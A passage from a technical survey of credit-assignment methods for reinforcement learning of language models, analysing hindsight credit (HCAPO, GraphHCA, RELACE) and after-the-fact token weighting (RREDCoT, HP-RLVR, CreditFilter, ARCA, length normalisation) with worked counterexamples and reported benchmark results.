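where $h_k(a\mid s,s_k)$ is the probability that the policy chose $a$, given that it reached state $s_k$ after $k$ steps. If the action made no difference to reaching that state, the ratio is 1, and the reward received there drops out of the advantage. This removes noise that the action did not cause.

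In text generation, this version is exact but useless. Every later state is a longer prefix that contains the token in question, so $h_k$ is 1 for the token the model wrote and 0 for every other token. Substituting these values gives back the ordinary policy gradient, with the full score as each token's credit. This version can help only when states do not record how the model reached them, such as a web page that an agent can open from several others. In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues developed a successor that measures contributions to the rewards themselves and so conditions on less detail.

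The score can also reveal which token was chosen. A reward model's scores are so finely graded that almost every completion has a different one, so the whole response can be inferred from its exact score. The hindsight probability of each token in the response is then 1, and the token's credit is $(1-\pi(a\mid s))R$. On average, this credit no longer equals the advantage, because the identity for $V(s)$ requires every return possible from $s$ to remain possible after $a$. Harutyunyan and colleagues state this condition in their theorem.

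In the earlier example where C scores 1 and D scores 0.8, each score identifies its token. If $p$ is the probability of C, the credits are $1-p$ for C and $0.8p$ for D, and the expected update to C's logit is $p(1-p)(1-1.8p)$. Training settles where this update is zero, at $p\approx 0.56$, with an expected score of 0.91 instead of the optimal 1, even though all the hindsight probabilities are exact. With scores of 0 and 1, the condition fails only for tokens that can never lead to success. Their credit is 0 when it should be negative, which weakens the updates that lower their probability.

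Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the state-based and return-based versions on small diagnostic tasks, averaging results over 100 runs. They grouped returns into 3 or 10 bins, so that a return no longer identified the action, and found that the return-based version was sensitive to the number of bins. In one task, the first action alone decides whether the episode ends in a reward or a penalty, and the steps in between add random noise. The state-based version tolerated the noise best. The return-based version did about as well as ordinary policy gradient, because it first had to learn the distribution of the noise.

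The same task shows that a method can get good results without exact credit. In one variant, the learner had to bootstrap from intermediate states that look the same whichever action came first. Exact hindsight probabilities would carry no information there, but the state-based version still learned. Harutyunyan and colleagues traced this to the estimate of $h$ changing faster than the policy, which happened to push the policy in the right direction.

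### Baselines that read the future

The term $(\pi/h)R$ in the advantage formula acts as a baseline, although it depends on the return and the chosen action. It does not bias the update because its average is $V(s)$ for every action. In general, a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged if, given the prefix, its average is the same whichever token comes next. A baseline computed from the rest of the response usually fails this condition, unlike one computed only from reference information.

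According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a single action explains only a small part of the variation in returns, so a baseline that uses future information could remove much more noise than one that uses only the current state. But *Hindsight Value Function for Variance Reduction in Stochastic Dynamic Environment* (2021) points out that if a baseline predicts the return perfectly from the future, it equals the return, so every credit is zero and the model learns nothing.

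A less extreme baseline can reverse the update. Suppose a model writes code and at first chooses approach A or B equally often. With A, 90% of programs run, and 80% of those pass the tests. With B, only 50% run, but 90% of those pass. Overall, A passes 72% of the time and B 45%. From each program's score, the trainer subtracts the average score of programs with the same outcome, which is about 0.84 for those that ran and 0 for those that crashed. A's average credit becomes −0.03 and B's +0.03, because the baseline removes the credit A earns for producing programs that run more often. The signs stay the same however often the model chooses A, so training ends with B and a pass rate of 45%.

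Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this bias by requiring the hindsight information to be independent of the agent's action given the state. Any function of the state and such information then has the same average whichever action is taken in that state, so it is a valid baseline. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the action itself as the clearest example of information that violates this condition, since no other action could have produced it. The coding example violates it less obviously, because whether the program runs depends on the approach.

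When a model writes text on its own, little of the rest of the response passes this test, because later tokens depend on earlier ones. Chance events outside the model can pass it. If a website is down half the time whatever an agent does, the trainer can use separate baselines for runs with and without an outage, which doesn't penalize the agent for outages. Nota, Thomas and Da Silva (2021), in *Posterior Value Functions*, use later observations to infer parts of an earlier state that the agent could not see. They prove that their baselines are unbiased and never increase the variance. A prefix has no hidden parts, so this method can also help only when the model interacts with something outside its own text.

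Another option is to use the future to shape what a network learns without using it as a baseline. *Value-driven Hindsight Modelling* (2020) trains a network to predict, from the present state, the features of the future that help to forecast the return, so the resulting value estimate depends only on the state. *Policy Gradients Incorporating the Future* (Venuto, Lau and colleagues, 2021) lets both the policy and the critic read a summary of the future during training. When the agent acts, it draws the summary from a distribution that depends only on the current state, and a KL penalty keeps this distribution close to the one used in training. The penalty limits how much information the summary carries about the future, but Mesnard and colleagues' condition concerns which information it carries, and a single bit is enough to reveal which of two equally likely actions the agent took.

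### HCAPO asks the model itself

Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the hindsight distribution. In March 2026, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, replaced this network with the language model itself. Their method, HCAPO, trains agents whose actions are whole turns, such as a search or a click. After the run, HCAPO adds the final outcome to the prompt and measures how likely the model now finds each action that it took. (Self-distillation uses a similar comparison of the model's probabilities with and without extra information.) For an action $a_t$ of $|a_t|$ tokens, the score is

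$$\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)=\Big(\prod_j \pi(y_j\mid y_{<j},s_t,s_{\text{final}})\Big)^{1/(5|a_t|)} .$$

The exponent averages over the tokens of the action and then flattens the differences between actions. HCAPO divides this score by its average over all actions in the run and clips the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. It then multiplies the discounted return by this clipped ratio $\rho_t$ and standardises the product over the group of runs. Finally, it sets negative values in successful runs to zero and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

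The identity requires dividing by $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, the probability of the action before the outcome was known. Tan and colleagues correctly argue that this probability is the average of the hindsight probability over all possible outcomes, but they approximate it by the average over the actions in one run, which is a different quantity. Suppose a run contains a routine step, which has a probability of 0.95 with or without the outcome, and a decisive step, whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 once the outcome is known. The exact ratios are 1 and 2. If each action is a single token, HCAPO's ratios are about 1.05 and 0.95, so the routine step gets more credit than the decisive one.

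Even with exact ratios, HCAPO would depart from the identity. The identity multiplies $h/\pi$ by the returns of all runs from the state, while HCAPO multiplies it by the return of the run that took the action. With scores of 0 or 1 and no discount, the exact ratio is $Q/V$, so the average product is $Q^2/V$ instead of $Q$. In the example with success rates of 80% and 20%, this gives 1.28 and 0.08 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, though the better action still ranks first. The correct formula for the action taken uses the inverted ratio, $\pi/h$.

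Clipping leaves the ratio with a fairly small effect. Suppose half the runs in a group succeed and there is no discount. The second term is then about −1 for every action in a failed run and between 0.6 and 1.4 for an action in a successful one. It mostly repeats the GRPO advantage, with an adjustment of up to 0.4 from the ratio. If every run succeeds, the GRPO advantage is zero, but HCAPO still reinforces actions with above-average products, so training continues to change the policy.

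Tan and colleagues tested HCAPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, HCAPO had a success rate of 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Sharing each action's credit with the previous action raised the ALFWorld figure to 96.9%. On seven question-answering datasets, Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3% for HCAPO, but the individual results average 47.3%. GiGPO, an earlier method by Feng and colleagues that compares the returns of actions taken from the same state, averages 47.2%.

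Tan and colleagues tested the hindsight signal by varying the weight of the second term. On ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success rose from 72.8% at a weight of 0 to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0% at weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. But the second term also includes a discount of 0.95 per step, which the GRPO advantage lacks. A training run with all ratios fixed at 1 would have separated the effect of the discount from that of the hindsight signal. The discount gives more credit to successes that finish sooner, so it could also partly explain why episodes on WebShop became shorter, at about 5.8 steps against 7.8 with GRPO.

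### GraphHCA turns the ratio into a value estimate

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, published in September, avoid asking the model about hindsight at all. They condition on success and assume that each action always leads to the same next state $s'$. Write $\Phi(s)$ for the probability of eventual success from $s$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{h(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)} .$$

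In the example with two approaches, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by $\Phi(s)=0.5$ gives the exact advantage, 0.3. The right-hand side uses only forward-looking probabilities, so under these assumptions the hindsight ratio carries the same information as a perfect critic. The equation also holds for single tokens, with prefixes as the states, whenever the score is 0 or 1.

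GraphHCA estimates $\Phi$ from eight runs of the same task. It merges identical states of the environment into a graph and records how often the agent took each action from each state. It then works backwards from the ends of the runs, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, using

$$\hat\Phi(s)=0.95\sum_a \hat q(a\mid s)\,\hat\Phi(s'_a),$$

where $\hat q$ is the observed frequency of each action and $s'_a$ is the state it leads to. The credit for an action is $\log\hat\Phi(s')-\log\hat\Phi(s)$, with a floor of 0.01 on $\hat\Phi$ to keep the logarithm finite. GraphHCA standardises these credits among the actions taken from the same state and adds them to the GRPO advantage.

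The exact ratio also requires the chance of success to depend only on the current state of the environment. This is not quite true of these agents, because they see their two most recent steps as well as the current observation. ALFWorld also stops them after 50 steps, so success is less likely from a state reached near the limit than from the same state reached early on. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that merging states mixes visits with different histories and amounts of time left.

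Taking logarithms and standardising change the sizes of the credits but not their order within a state, so with the exact $\Phi$ the best action in each state would still receive the most credit. The discount, however, can change the order. If one route succeeds 90% of the time and needs ten more steps, while another succeeds 70% of the time and needs two, their discounted values are $0.9\times0.95^{10}\approx0.54$ and $0.7\times0.95^2\approx0.63$. GraphHCA therefore gives more credit to the less reliable route.

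Adding the GRPO advantage does not correct this. In a large group, the GRPO advantages of the two routes differ by at most 0.67 in favour of the reliable one. Standardising two different values always leaves them at least 2 apart, so the combined credit favours the less reliable route whatever the mix of routes. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, training ends with a success rate of 70%, although 90% was achievable. Zhu and colleagues describe this preference for short, unreliable routes as a danger of heavy discounting. In their tests on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, success fell from 95.7% at a discount of 0.95 to 90.7% at 0.55, where the floor also erased differences between distant states.

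Two other comparisons with the same model suggest that the quality of the value estimate matters. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average over actions with the best action observed, the success rate fell from 95.7% to 90.1%. With the step-level credit alone, the success rate was 92.5%, compared with 71.1% for GRPO alone. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a vision-language model reached 84.0% with GraphHCA, 79.0% with GiGPO and 71.1% with GRPO. Building the graph and computing the credit took about 0.06% of the training time, whereas HCAPO uses 8.3% of training time to score actions in hindsight.

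### RELACE restores the missing denominator

In October, *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) added the denominator missing from HCAPO. RELACE scores every action twice with the same model, once in its original context and once with the outcome added, and divides the second score by the first. It divides this ratio by its average over the run, clips the result to between 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies the discounted return by it. Like GiGPO, it compares the results among actions taken from matching states. It keeps HCAPO's smoothing between neighbouring actions, its removal of negative values in successful runs, and the GRPO advantage.

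In the example of the routine and decisive steps, RELACE's ratios would be 1 and 2 before normalisation, so the decisive step now gets more credit. RELACE averages each score over the action's tokens, which weakens the signal for longer actions. If the exact ratio for a 20-token action is 4, RELACE computes its twentieth root, about 1.07. Like HCAPO, it also multiplies the ratio by the return of the run that took the action. Chakrabarti and Indurthi say that their scores are practical substitutes for the hindsight distribution and that the identity does not make the estimate unbiased.

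The paper's own measurements show that the scores are far from true hindsight probabilities. If they were true probabilities, the average log-probability of the actions taken would be at least as high with the outcome as without it, because learning the outcome cannot, on average, make the action harder to guess. Over the first 50 training steps on WebShop, the average score was 0.92 in the original context and 0.28 with the outcome. These are averages of per-token scores, not of their logarithms, but such a large drop is hard to reconcile with a true hindsight distribution.

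The prompt's wording may explain it. RELACE's hindsight prompt replaces the original task with an instruction to reach exactly the final page or observation. RELACE therefore measures how the model would act if told to get there, which can differ from how it probably acted given that it got there. Dividing by the run's average removes a drop that affects all actions equally, but not one that affects some more than others.

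RELACE also discounts heavily, by 0.6 per step. If two successful runs pass through the same state and one takes one more step to finish, its discounted return is 0.6 times that of the shorter run. The hindsight weights can raise this ratio by a factor of at most 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, to 0.9. The shorter run therefore always has the higher weighted return, except at a run's last action, where smoothing narrows the gap. Among successful runs, the hindsight scores mostly affect the ranking of actions that are equally far from the end.

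On WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO reached 73.8%, a version of RELACE that doesn't divide by the original score reached 75.8%, and full RELACE reached 79.4%. The difference between the two RELACE results supports including the division, though the standard deviation of full RELACE's result was 2.7 points. The comparison with GiGPO is less informative, because Chakrabarti and Indurthi ran GiGPO with a discount factor of 0.95.

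### How close the three methods come

The table gives the success rates, in per cent, that each paper reports for its own method and for the two methods without hindsight probabilities.

| Paper's method and model size | ALFWorld: GRPO | GiGPO | Own method | WebShop: GRPO | GiGPO | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO, 1.5B | 72.8 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 56.8 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| HCAPO, 7B | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
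| GraphHCA, 1.5B | 71.1 | 89.5 | 95.7 | 64.1 | 74.2 | 81.3 |
| GraphHCA, 7B | 73.4 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| RELACE, 1.5B | 77.9 | 90.9 | 96.4 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| RELACE, 7B | 83.3 | 94.3 | 97.7 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 82.3 |

All three methods beat GRPO by a wide margin, but most of the gain on ALFWorld does not require hindsight probabilities. GiGPO, which does not use them, achieves 18 of GraphHCA's 25 points of improvement with the smaller model, and 13 of RELACE's 18. The results for GRPO and GiGPO also vary by several points between papers, so small differences mean little. The two later papers copy HCAPO's results from Tan and colleagues but report higher GiGPO results than Tan and colleagues do. In the later papers, GiGPO therefore beats HCAPO on both benchmarks and at both model sizes.

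For the credit to be exact, the hindsight probabilities must match the current policy's behaviour, and the outcome must not rule out the actions being compared. The formula must also pair each ratio with the right set of returns, and later steps such as discounting and clipping must not distort the result. None of the three methods meets all these requirements. HCAPO does not compute the ratio in the identity. RELACE computes a ratio of the right form, but from scores that are not hindsight probabilities. GraphHCA's ratio is exact under its assumptions, and without the discount its credits would rank the actions in each state correctly. That ranking is enough to favour the best action, but not to reproduce the policy gradient. GraphHCA relies on estimating the chance of success from each state, as a critic does.

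## What is optimised when the update for each token is weighted after the fact?

Hindsight credit assignment tries to calculate what each token was worth. A larger family of methods is less ambitious. These methods keep the single advantage that GRPO gives to a whole response and multiply it by a token weight, so that some tokens receive more of it than others. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, writes the update for one response as

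$$A(y)\sum_t w_t(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t),\qquad w_t\ge 0,\quad \sum_t w_t=1,$$

where $A(y)$ is the advantage of the finished response $y$. Most methods compute the weights after the response is complete. The weights never enter the score, so the policies that maximise return and the KL-regularised optimum stay where they were. The open question is whether training still heads there.

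### Each token gets only its own share

RUDDER's theorem is about the sum of a response's rewards, and a learner optimises that sum only if each token's credit includes the rewards that come later. Under token weighting, a token's credit is only $w_tA$, so the updates are the same as if the learner treated $w_tA$ as a reward and used a discount factor of zero. The rest of $A$ goes into the updates of other tokens, so the total does not affect this token's update. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that weights adding up to 1 leave the optimal policy unchanged.

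Let $c(v)$ be the average of $w_tA$ over all responses that continue a given prefix $s_t$ with token $v$. If each prefix has its own logits, the expected update to the logit of $v$ is $\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\,(c(v)-\bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is the average of $c$ under the policy. Training therefore favours the token with the highest average weighted advantage, which need not be the token with the highest expected score.

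### Which weights can favour the worse choice?

Suppose the model makes a single choice between C and D, with expected scores $Q_C>Q_D$, and the trainer subtracts the average score of a large group. If the model picks C with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-p)(Q_C-Q_D)$ for C and $-p(Q_C-Q_D)$ for D. Positive weights that depend only on the choice leave the signs of these advantages unchanged, so C still gets more credit. The weights can change the speed of learning but cannot make D the end point. The same holds with more than two options. Near a policy that always picks an inferior option, that option's average advantage is close to zero and the best option's is positive, so training moves away from that policy.

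Weights that depend only on the outcome are also safe if scores are 0 or 1. Let $u_1$ be the weight after a success, $u_0$ the weight after a failure and $b$ a baseline between 0 and 1. An option that succeeds with probability $Q$ has an average credit of

$$Q\,u_1(1-b)-(1-Q)\,u_0\,b \;=\; Q\,\big[u_1(1-b)+u_0\,b\big]-u_0\,b,$$

which rises with $Q$.

The optimal policy can change when a token's weight depends on both the model's choice and the outcome. In the following example, each response's weights add up to 1 because any weight not given to the choice goes to tokens that are the same whatever the model chooses.

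| Choice | Success rate | Weight after success | Weight after failure | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60% | 0.2 | 0.8 | $0.12-0.44b$ |
| D | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.25-0.5b$ |

The group's average score $b$ ranges from 0.5 if the model always picks D to 0.6 if it always picks C. At $b=0.5$ the credits are −0.10 for C and 0 for D, and at $b=0.6$ they are −0.144 and −0.05. D gets more credit at every mixture of the two, so training ends with the model always picking D and succeeding 50% of the time. C gets less because the weighting gives it most of the negative credit when it fails and little of the positive credit when it succeeds. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, scales both credits equally, so it doesn't change the result.

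A KL penalty doesn't fix this. Without the division by the standard deviation, and with a reference model that picks C and D equally often, the KL-regularised optimum for $\beta=0.1$ picks C 73% of the time. Training with the weighted update and the exact gradient of the penalty instead converges to a policy that picks C 27% of the time.

The reassuring result for weights that depend only on the choice also requires an accurate baseline. Suppose an agent's web search fails half the time whatever it does, and a run with a failed search scores 0. After a successful search, the agent chooses between C, which succeeds 90% of the time, and D, which succeeds 80% of the time. The baseline, the group's average score, is then between 0.40 and 0.45, well below the success rate of either option. With weights of 0.3 for C and 0.6 for D, C's credit is at most 0.15 and D's is at least 0.21, so training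 ends with D. Without the weights, the inaccurate baseline would only add noise.

### RREDCoT's segment weights

RREDCoT, the segment-level method based on RUDDER that Ielanskyi and colleagues published in June 2026, is a form of token weighting. It cuts the text at line breaks and similar markers, then merges the neighbouring segments in which the model was least uncertain until the desired number remains. At each boundary between segments, the model calculates, without generating anything, how probable it finds the reference answer ($\hat R$) and the reference solution ($\hat v$). The score of a segment is the change it brings about in the two together:

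$$\sigma_t=\hat R_{t+1}-\hat R_t+\hat v_{t+1}-\hat v_t .$$

RREDCoT normalises these scores over the response and multiplies GRPO's advantage by them.

Ielanskyi and colleagues state that the weights must add up to 1 to preserve the return, and conclude from RUDDER's theorem that such weights leave the objective unbiased and lead to the same optimal policy. The optimal policy is indeed the same, but training in the example with C and D still ends with D, even though the weights there also add up to 1.

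Moreover, the paper's main experiment used L1 normalisation, which divides each score by the sum of the absolute values. Scores of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3 become weights of 0.5, −0.125 and 0.375, which add up to 0.75. The weights therefore violate the paper's own condition whenever one segment raises the estimate and another lowers it.

Negative weights are a bigger problem if the trainer multiplies them by the advantage, as in the paper's formula. A failed response has a negative advantage, so a negative weight gives positive credit to the segment that lost the correct answer. Suppose again that C and D succeed 60% and 50% of the time, that the estimates of the chance of success are exact, and that everything after the choice is one segment. When the model nearly always picks C, picking D lowers the estimate, and D's average advantage is also negative. The product is positive, so D becomes more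 likely. Training settles with the model picking C about 67% of the time, although always picking C would be best.

A smaller experiment avoided negative weights by using a softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. But the experiment measured progress towards the model's own answer instead of the reference answer, so the weights used hindsight and depended on the outcome.

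In their main experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems for 500 steps, with responses of up to 25,000 tokens. They report these accuracies in per cent.

| | AIME24 | AIME25 | AIME26 | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.2 | 42.9 | 26.7 | 90.6 | 78.1 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 91.5 | 80.4 |
| RREDCoT | 90.8 | 58.3 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 82.3 |

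RREDCoT did better on four of the five tests, and GRPO did better on AIME25. Each AIME test has 30 problems from a competition for school students, and the model answered each problem eight times. GRPO's lead on AIME25 was 4 answers out of 240, and RREDCoT's lead on AIME24 was 14. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so RREDCoT used half of GRPO's rate, and its runs took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. They argue that no model fully converges on a task as broad as reasoning, so faster learning amounts to a better final result. That is a reasonable argument for using RREDCoT, but it isn't evidence about which policy training would converge to.

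### HP-RLVR compares two views of the same token

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, published in October, make no claim that the target stays the same. Their method, HP-RLVR, samples one response per prompt and uses the average score of all earlier responses, to any prompt, as the baseline $b$. After the response is complete, the model predicts each token twice. The first prediction, $p_t$, uses the prefix alone. The second, $q_t$, also uses the rest of the response and a report of the outcome, such as "the solution passed 7 of 10 tests". The credit is

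$$(R-b)\,w_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(p_t,q_t)}{\log 2}.$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. The weight is 0 if the two predictions agree and 1 if they have no token in common. If hindsight changes the odds between two tokens from 50:50 to 90:10, the weight is about 0.15.

Chen and colleagues prove that, without the weights, their baseline leaves the average update correct. They note that the proof fails when the weights are included, because $w_t$ depends on the sampled response, and say that HP-RLVR optimises a "weighted surrogate". They add that the divergence measures disagreement between predictions, not responsibility for the outcome.

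We can work out what the surrogate does in a simple case. Suppose the rest of the response makes it obvious which token came at position $t$, so that $q_t$ puts all its probability on that token. If the token had probability $\pi$ before, its weight is

$$w=1+\tfrac12\big[\pi\log_2\pi-(1+\pi)\log_2(1+\pi)\big].$$

This is 0.76 for a token with a probability of 10% and 0.05 for one with a probability of 90%, so rare choices get far more weight than common ones. (For agents, Chen and colleagues leave out the observation right after an action, since it could give the action away.)

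These weights have opposite effects on easy and hard prompts when every prompt has the same baseline, for example 0.4. On an easy prompt, where C succeeds 90% of the time and D 80%, both choices usually get positive updates, and the rarer choice gets larger ones. Training settles on choosing C about 54% of the time. On a hard prompt, where C succeeds 20% of the time and D 10%, both usually get negative updates, and the rarer choice again gets larger ones. A model that starts out choosing C less than about 42% of the time ends up always choosing D. Without the weights, the model would learn to always choose C in both cases.

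Real continuations seldom reveal a token so completely, and the experiments don't show how much of this happens in practice. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes for 100 steps and compared HP-RLVR with GRPO, which sampled eight responses per prompt. The table gives the best result from four checkpoints, in per cent.

| Model size | Maths: GRPO | HP-RLVR | Code: GRPO | HP-RLVR | ALFWorld: GRPO | HP-RLVR |
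|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.8 | 38.9 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 38.7 | 30.6 |
| 4B | 60.1 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 37.2 | 68.2 | 61.7 |
| 8B | 63.1 | 65.7 | 40.7 | 38.9 | 65.3 | 62.5 |

HP-RLVR did better than GRPO on mathematics at every model size and worse on code and household tasks. With the largest model, it trained 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast. HP-RLVR is appealing partly because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same score. With the 8-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, 49% of GRPO's recorded gradients were zero, compared with none of HP-RLVR's. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the two methods differ in the number of responses and the baseline as well as the weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that testing the weighting itself would require a run with every weight set to 1.

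### Weights from the model's own uncertainty

Other methods give more weight to tokens where the model was undecided. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) make the most careful argument for this in *CreditFilter*. They define a position's forking value as the variance, over the possible next tokens, of the chance of success. The sum of the forking values along a response, averaged over responses, equals the variance of the score. In the example with success rates of 60% and 50%, if C and D are equally likely, the choice between them has a forking value of 0.0025, which is about 1% of the total variance of 0.2475.

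Measuring forking values requires many extra continuations, so CreditFilter instead ranks the tokens of a response by the model's uncertainty when it chose them. If $q$ is a token's rank as a fraction of the response's length, its weight is $2^{-q/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is 0.10 for correct responses and 0.14 for wrong ones. Weights in correct responses have a floor of 0.1. The chance that two draws of the next token would differ declines with rank, and Zhao and colleagues chose the two values of $\lambda$ to match the rate of decline. CreditFilter also reduces the weights of correct responses on prompts that the model mostly solves, and returns to uniform weights when the model becomes very uncertain overall.

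The rank uses hindsight because it depends on the tokens that follow. A token that ranks 50th in a correct response of 500 tokens has a weight of 0.5. If the response continues with another 500 routine tokens, its weight rises to 0.71. An approach that leads to long stretches of routine text therefore gets more weight.

Zhao and colleagues address this by explicitly assuming that, given the prefix and the outcome, the response's length and the number of later tokens more uncertain than this one give no further information about how much the token changed the chance of success. This assumption rules out the counterexample for a choice between two options with different success rates. The rank then gives no information about which option the model took, so the average weight depends only on the prefix and the outcome, and with scores of 0 or 1 the better option remains favoured.

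The paper reports a test of this assumption on the model before training. Across the most uncertain 2.5% of tokens taken together, any departure from the assumption was within sampling error. In finer bands, the departure exceeded sampling error only in the top 0.25% of tokens in correct responses. This is encouraging, but training changes both response lengths and where the model is uncertain, and the test was not repeated on trained models.

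In experiments with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, CreditFilter beat DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, by 7.7 points on MATH500, 10.5 on AIME24 and 9.1 on AIME25, averaged over three runs. CreditFilter's responses were longer, so it trained on about twice as many tokens in the same number of steps. Zhao and colleagues report that it still led at equal numbers of training tokens.

ARCA instead weights each token by how far an adapter moves the model's final internal representation at that position, divided by the total over the response. An adapter is a small add-on that many trainers train while keeping the original model frozen. The distance moved at each position depends only on the text so far. Dividing by the total adds hindsight information, because an early token's weight shrinks if the adapter moves the representation a lot at later positions.

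Lafuente-Mercado says that weighting introduces bias compared with uniform credit, but that the reduction in noise may compensate for it. A test with one run per method and 200 held-out mathematics problems did not clearly show this benefit. When the model always chose its most likely token, it solved 62.0% of the problems after training with uniform weights, 59.0% with ARCA, and 52.0% with weights based on how unlikely each token was. With four attempts per problem, it solved 68.0% with ARCA and 67.5% with uniform weights. Each figure has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, which is too large to tell whether ARCA or uniform weighting is better.

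### Dividing by the response's length

Even ARCA's uniform weights use hindsight, because they are $1/T$ for a response of $T$ tokens and $T$ is unknown until the response ends. The original GRPO applies the same weights, since it averages the update over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. HP-RLVR also applies them, on top of its own weights. Length normalisation is therefore the most common kind of after-the-fact weighting, although few people would describe it that way.

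Weighting each token by $1/T$, where $T$ is the response's length in tokens, can reproduce the counterexample exactly. Suppose C is a thorough method that takes 500 tokens when it succeeds, but the model gives up after 125 tokens when it fails. D takes 200 tokens either way. The weights are then 0.002 when C succeeds, 0.008 when C fails, and 0.005 for D, which are the earlier example's weights divided by 100. Training ends with D, even though C succeeds 60% of the time and D succeeds 50% of the time.

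The opposite pattern also causes trouble. If C always takes 200 tokens, while D takes 100 when it succeeds and 1,000 when it fails, D's successes get ten times the weight of its failures, and training again ends with D. Length normalisation also leads the model to keep writing once a response can no longer be correct, because a longer wrong response gets a smaller penalty per token. With a baseline of 0.5, a token that leads to a wrong response of 100 tokens gets a credit of −0.005, and one that leads to a wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets −0.0005. By the same arithmetic, the model learns to be brief when it is right.

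Researchers disagree about which normalisation is faulty. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that dividing by response length creates a bias that makes responses longer, especially wrong ones. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, divides every response by the same constant, the maximum number of tokens allowed. Ielanskyi and colleagues instead argue that Dr. GRPO violates return equivalence and changes the optimal policy, because dividing by this constant does not make the weights of a response add up to 1.

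The calculations here support Liu and colleagues. If $M$ is the constant, every token's credit is $A/M$, so the average update is the ordinary policy gradient divided by $M$. This has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, and Adam, the usual optimiser, cancels constant factors, as Zhao and colleagues note. The trainer never treats $A/M$ as a reward for each token and sums these rewards. If it did, a longer correct response would collect more, and Ielanskyi and colleagues would be right. Neither normalisation changes the optimal policy, but only division by $T$ can lead training to a worse policy.

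They make the same objection to another variant, BNPO, which they describe as dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch. All responses in a batch then share one divisor. In a large batch, a single response hardly affects that divisor, so the possible bias is much smaller than with $1/T$.

### Crediting different rewards to different tokens

Many tasks have several rewards. For example, a database query must follow a format, run without errors and return the right result. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, standardises each reward separately within the group and adds up the advantages, but it still gives every token the same total advantage. Two papers from autumn 2026 instead assign each reward to the tokens that seem relevant to it.

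Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, find those tokens by replaying the finished response. For each reward, the model predicts every token once with the information used by all the checking programs, and once without the information for that reward. The relevance $q_{k,t}$ of token $t$ to reward $k$ is the distance between the two predictions, based on the same divergence as in HP-RLVR. With $\bar q_k$ for the average relevance over the response, the weight is

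$$w_{k,t}=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights follow relevance and is unrelated to the KL penalty. The weights average 1 over each response. The added information includes reference information, such as the correct query, and hindsight information, such as the error message from the model's own query. In one example, a query reads from a nonexistent table called "telefone", and most of the penalty falls on that word.

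The error became visible at the word "telefone", but the cause of an error can come much earlier. Suppose an instruction asks for certain keywords and forbids commas. The model can open with a bulleted list (C) or a long sentence (D). The success rates are as follows.

| Opening | All keywords present | No commas | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, bulleted list | 80% | 100% | 1.8 |
| D, long sentence | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

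If the penalty for commas falls entirely on the commas, the opening's credit comes only from the keywords, where D is ahead by 0.1. Training therefore ends with D even though C has the higher total. If we ignore the standardisation of each reward, the opening must receive more than a quarter of its uniform share of the comma reward for training to end with C. The problem occurs however accurately the method finds the commas. Reward-to-go with an ordinary reward for each comma would penalise the opening for the commas that follow it, but token weighting has no equivalent mechanism.

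Zhai and colleagues' setting of $\beta=0.5$ gives some protection, because every token keeps at least half of its uniform share of each reward. With this setting, C wins in the example unless the opening's weight for the keyword reward is above 2, which requires the opening's relevance to be more than three times the average. Their method averaged 73.2% accuracy on writing database queries with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 71.6% for GDPO. On tool calling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the required format in 97% of cases after ten training steps with their method, compared with 2% with GDPO. The model learned this reward, which depends on a few tokens, much faster with their method, but the final accuracies on this task were close.

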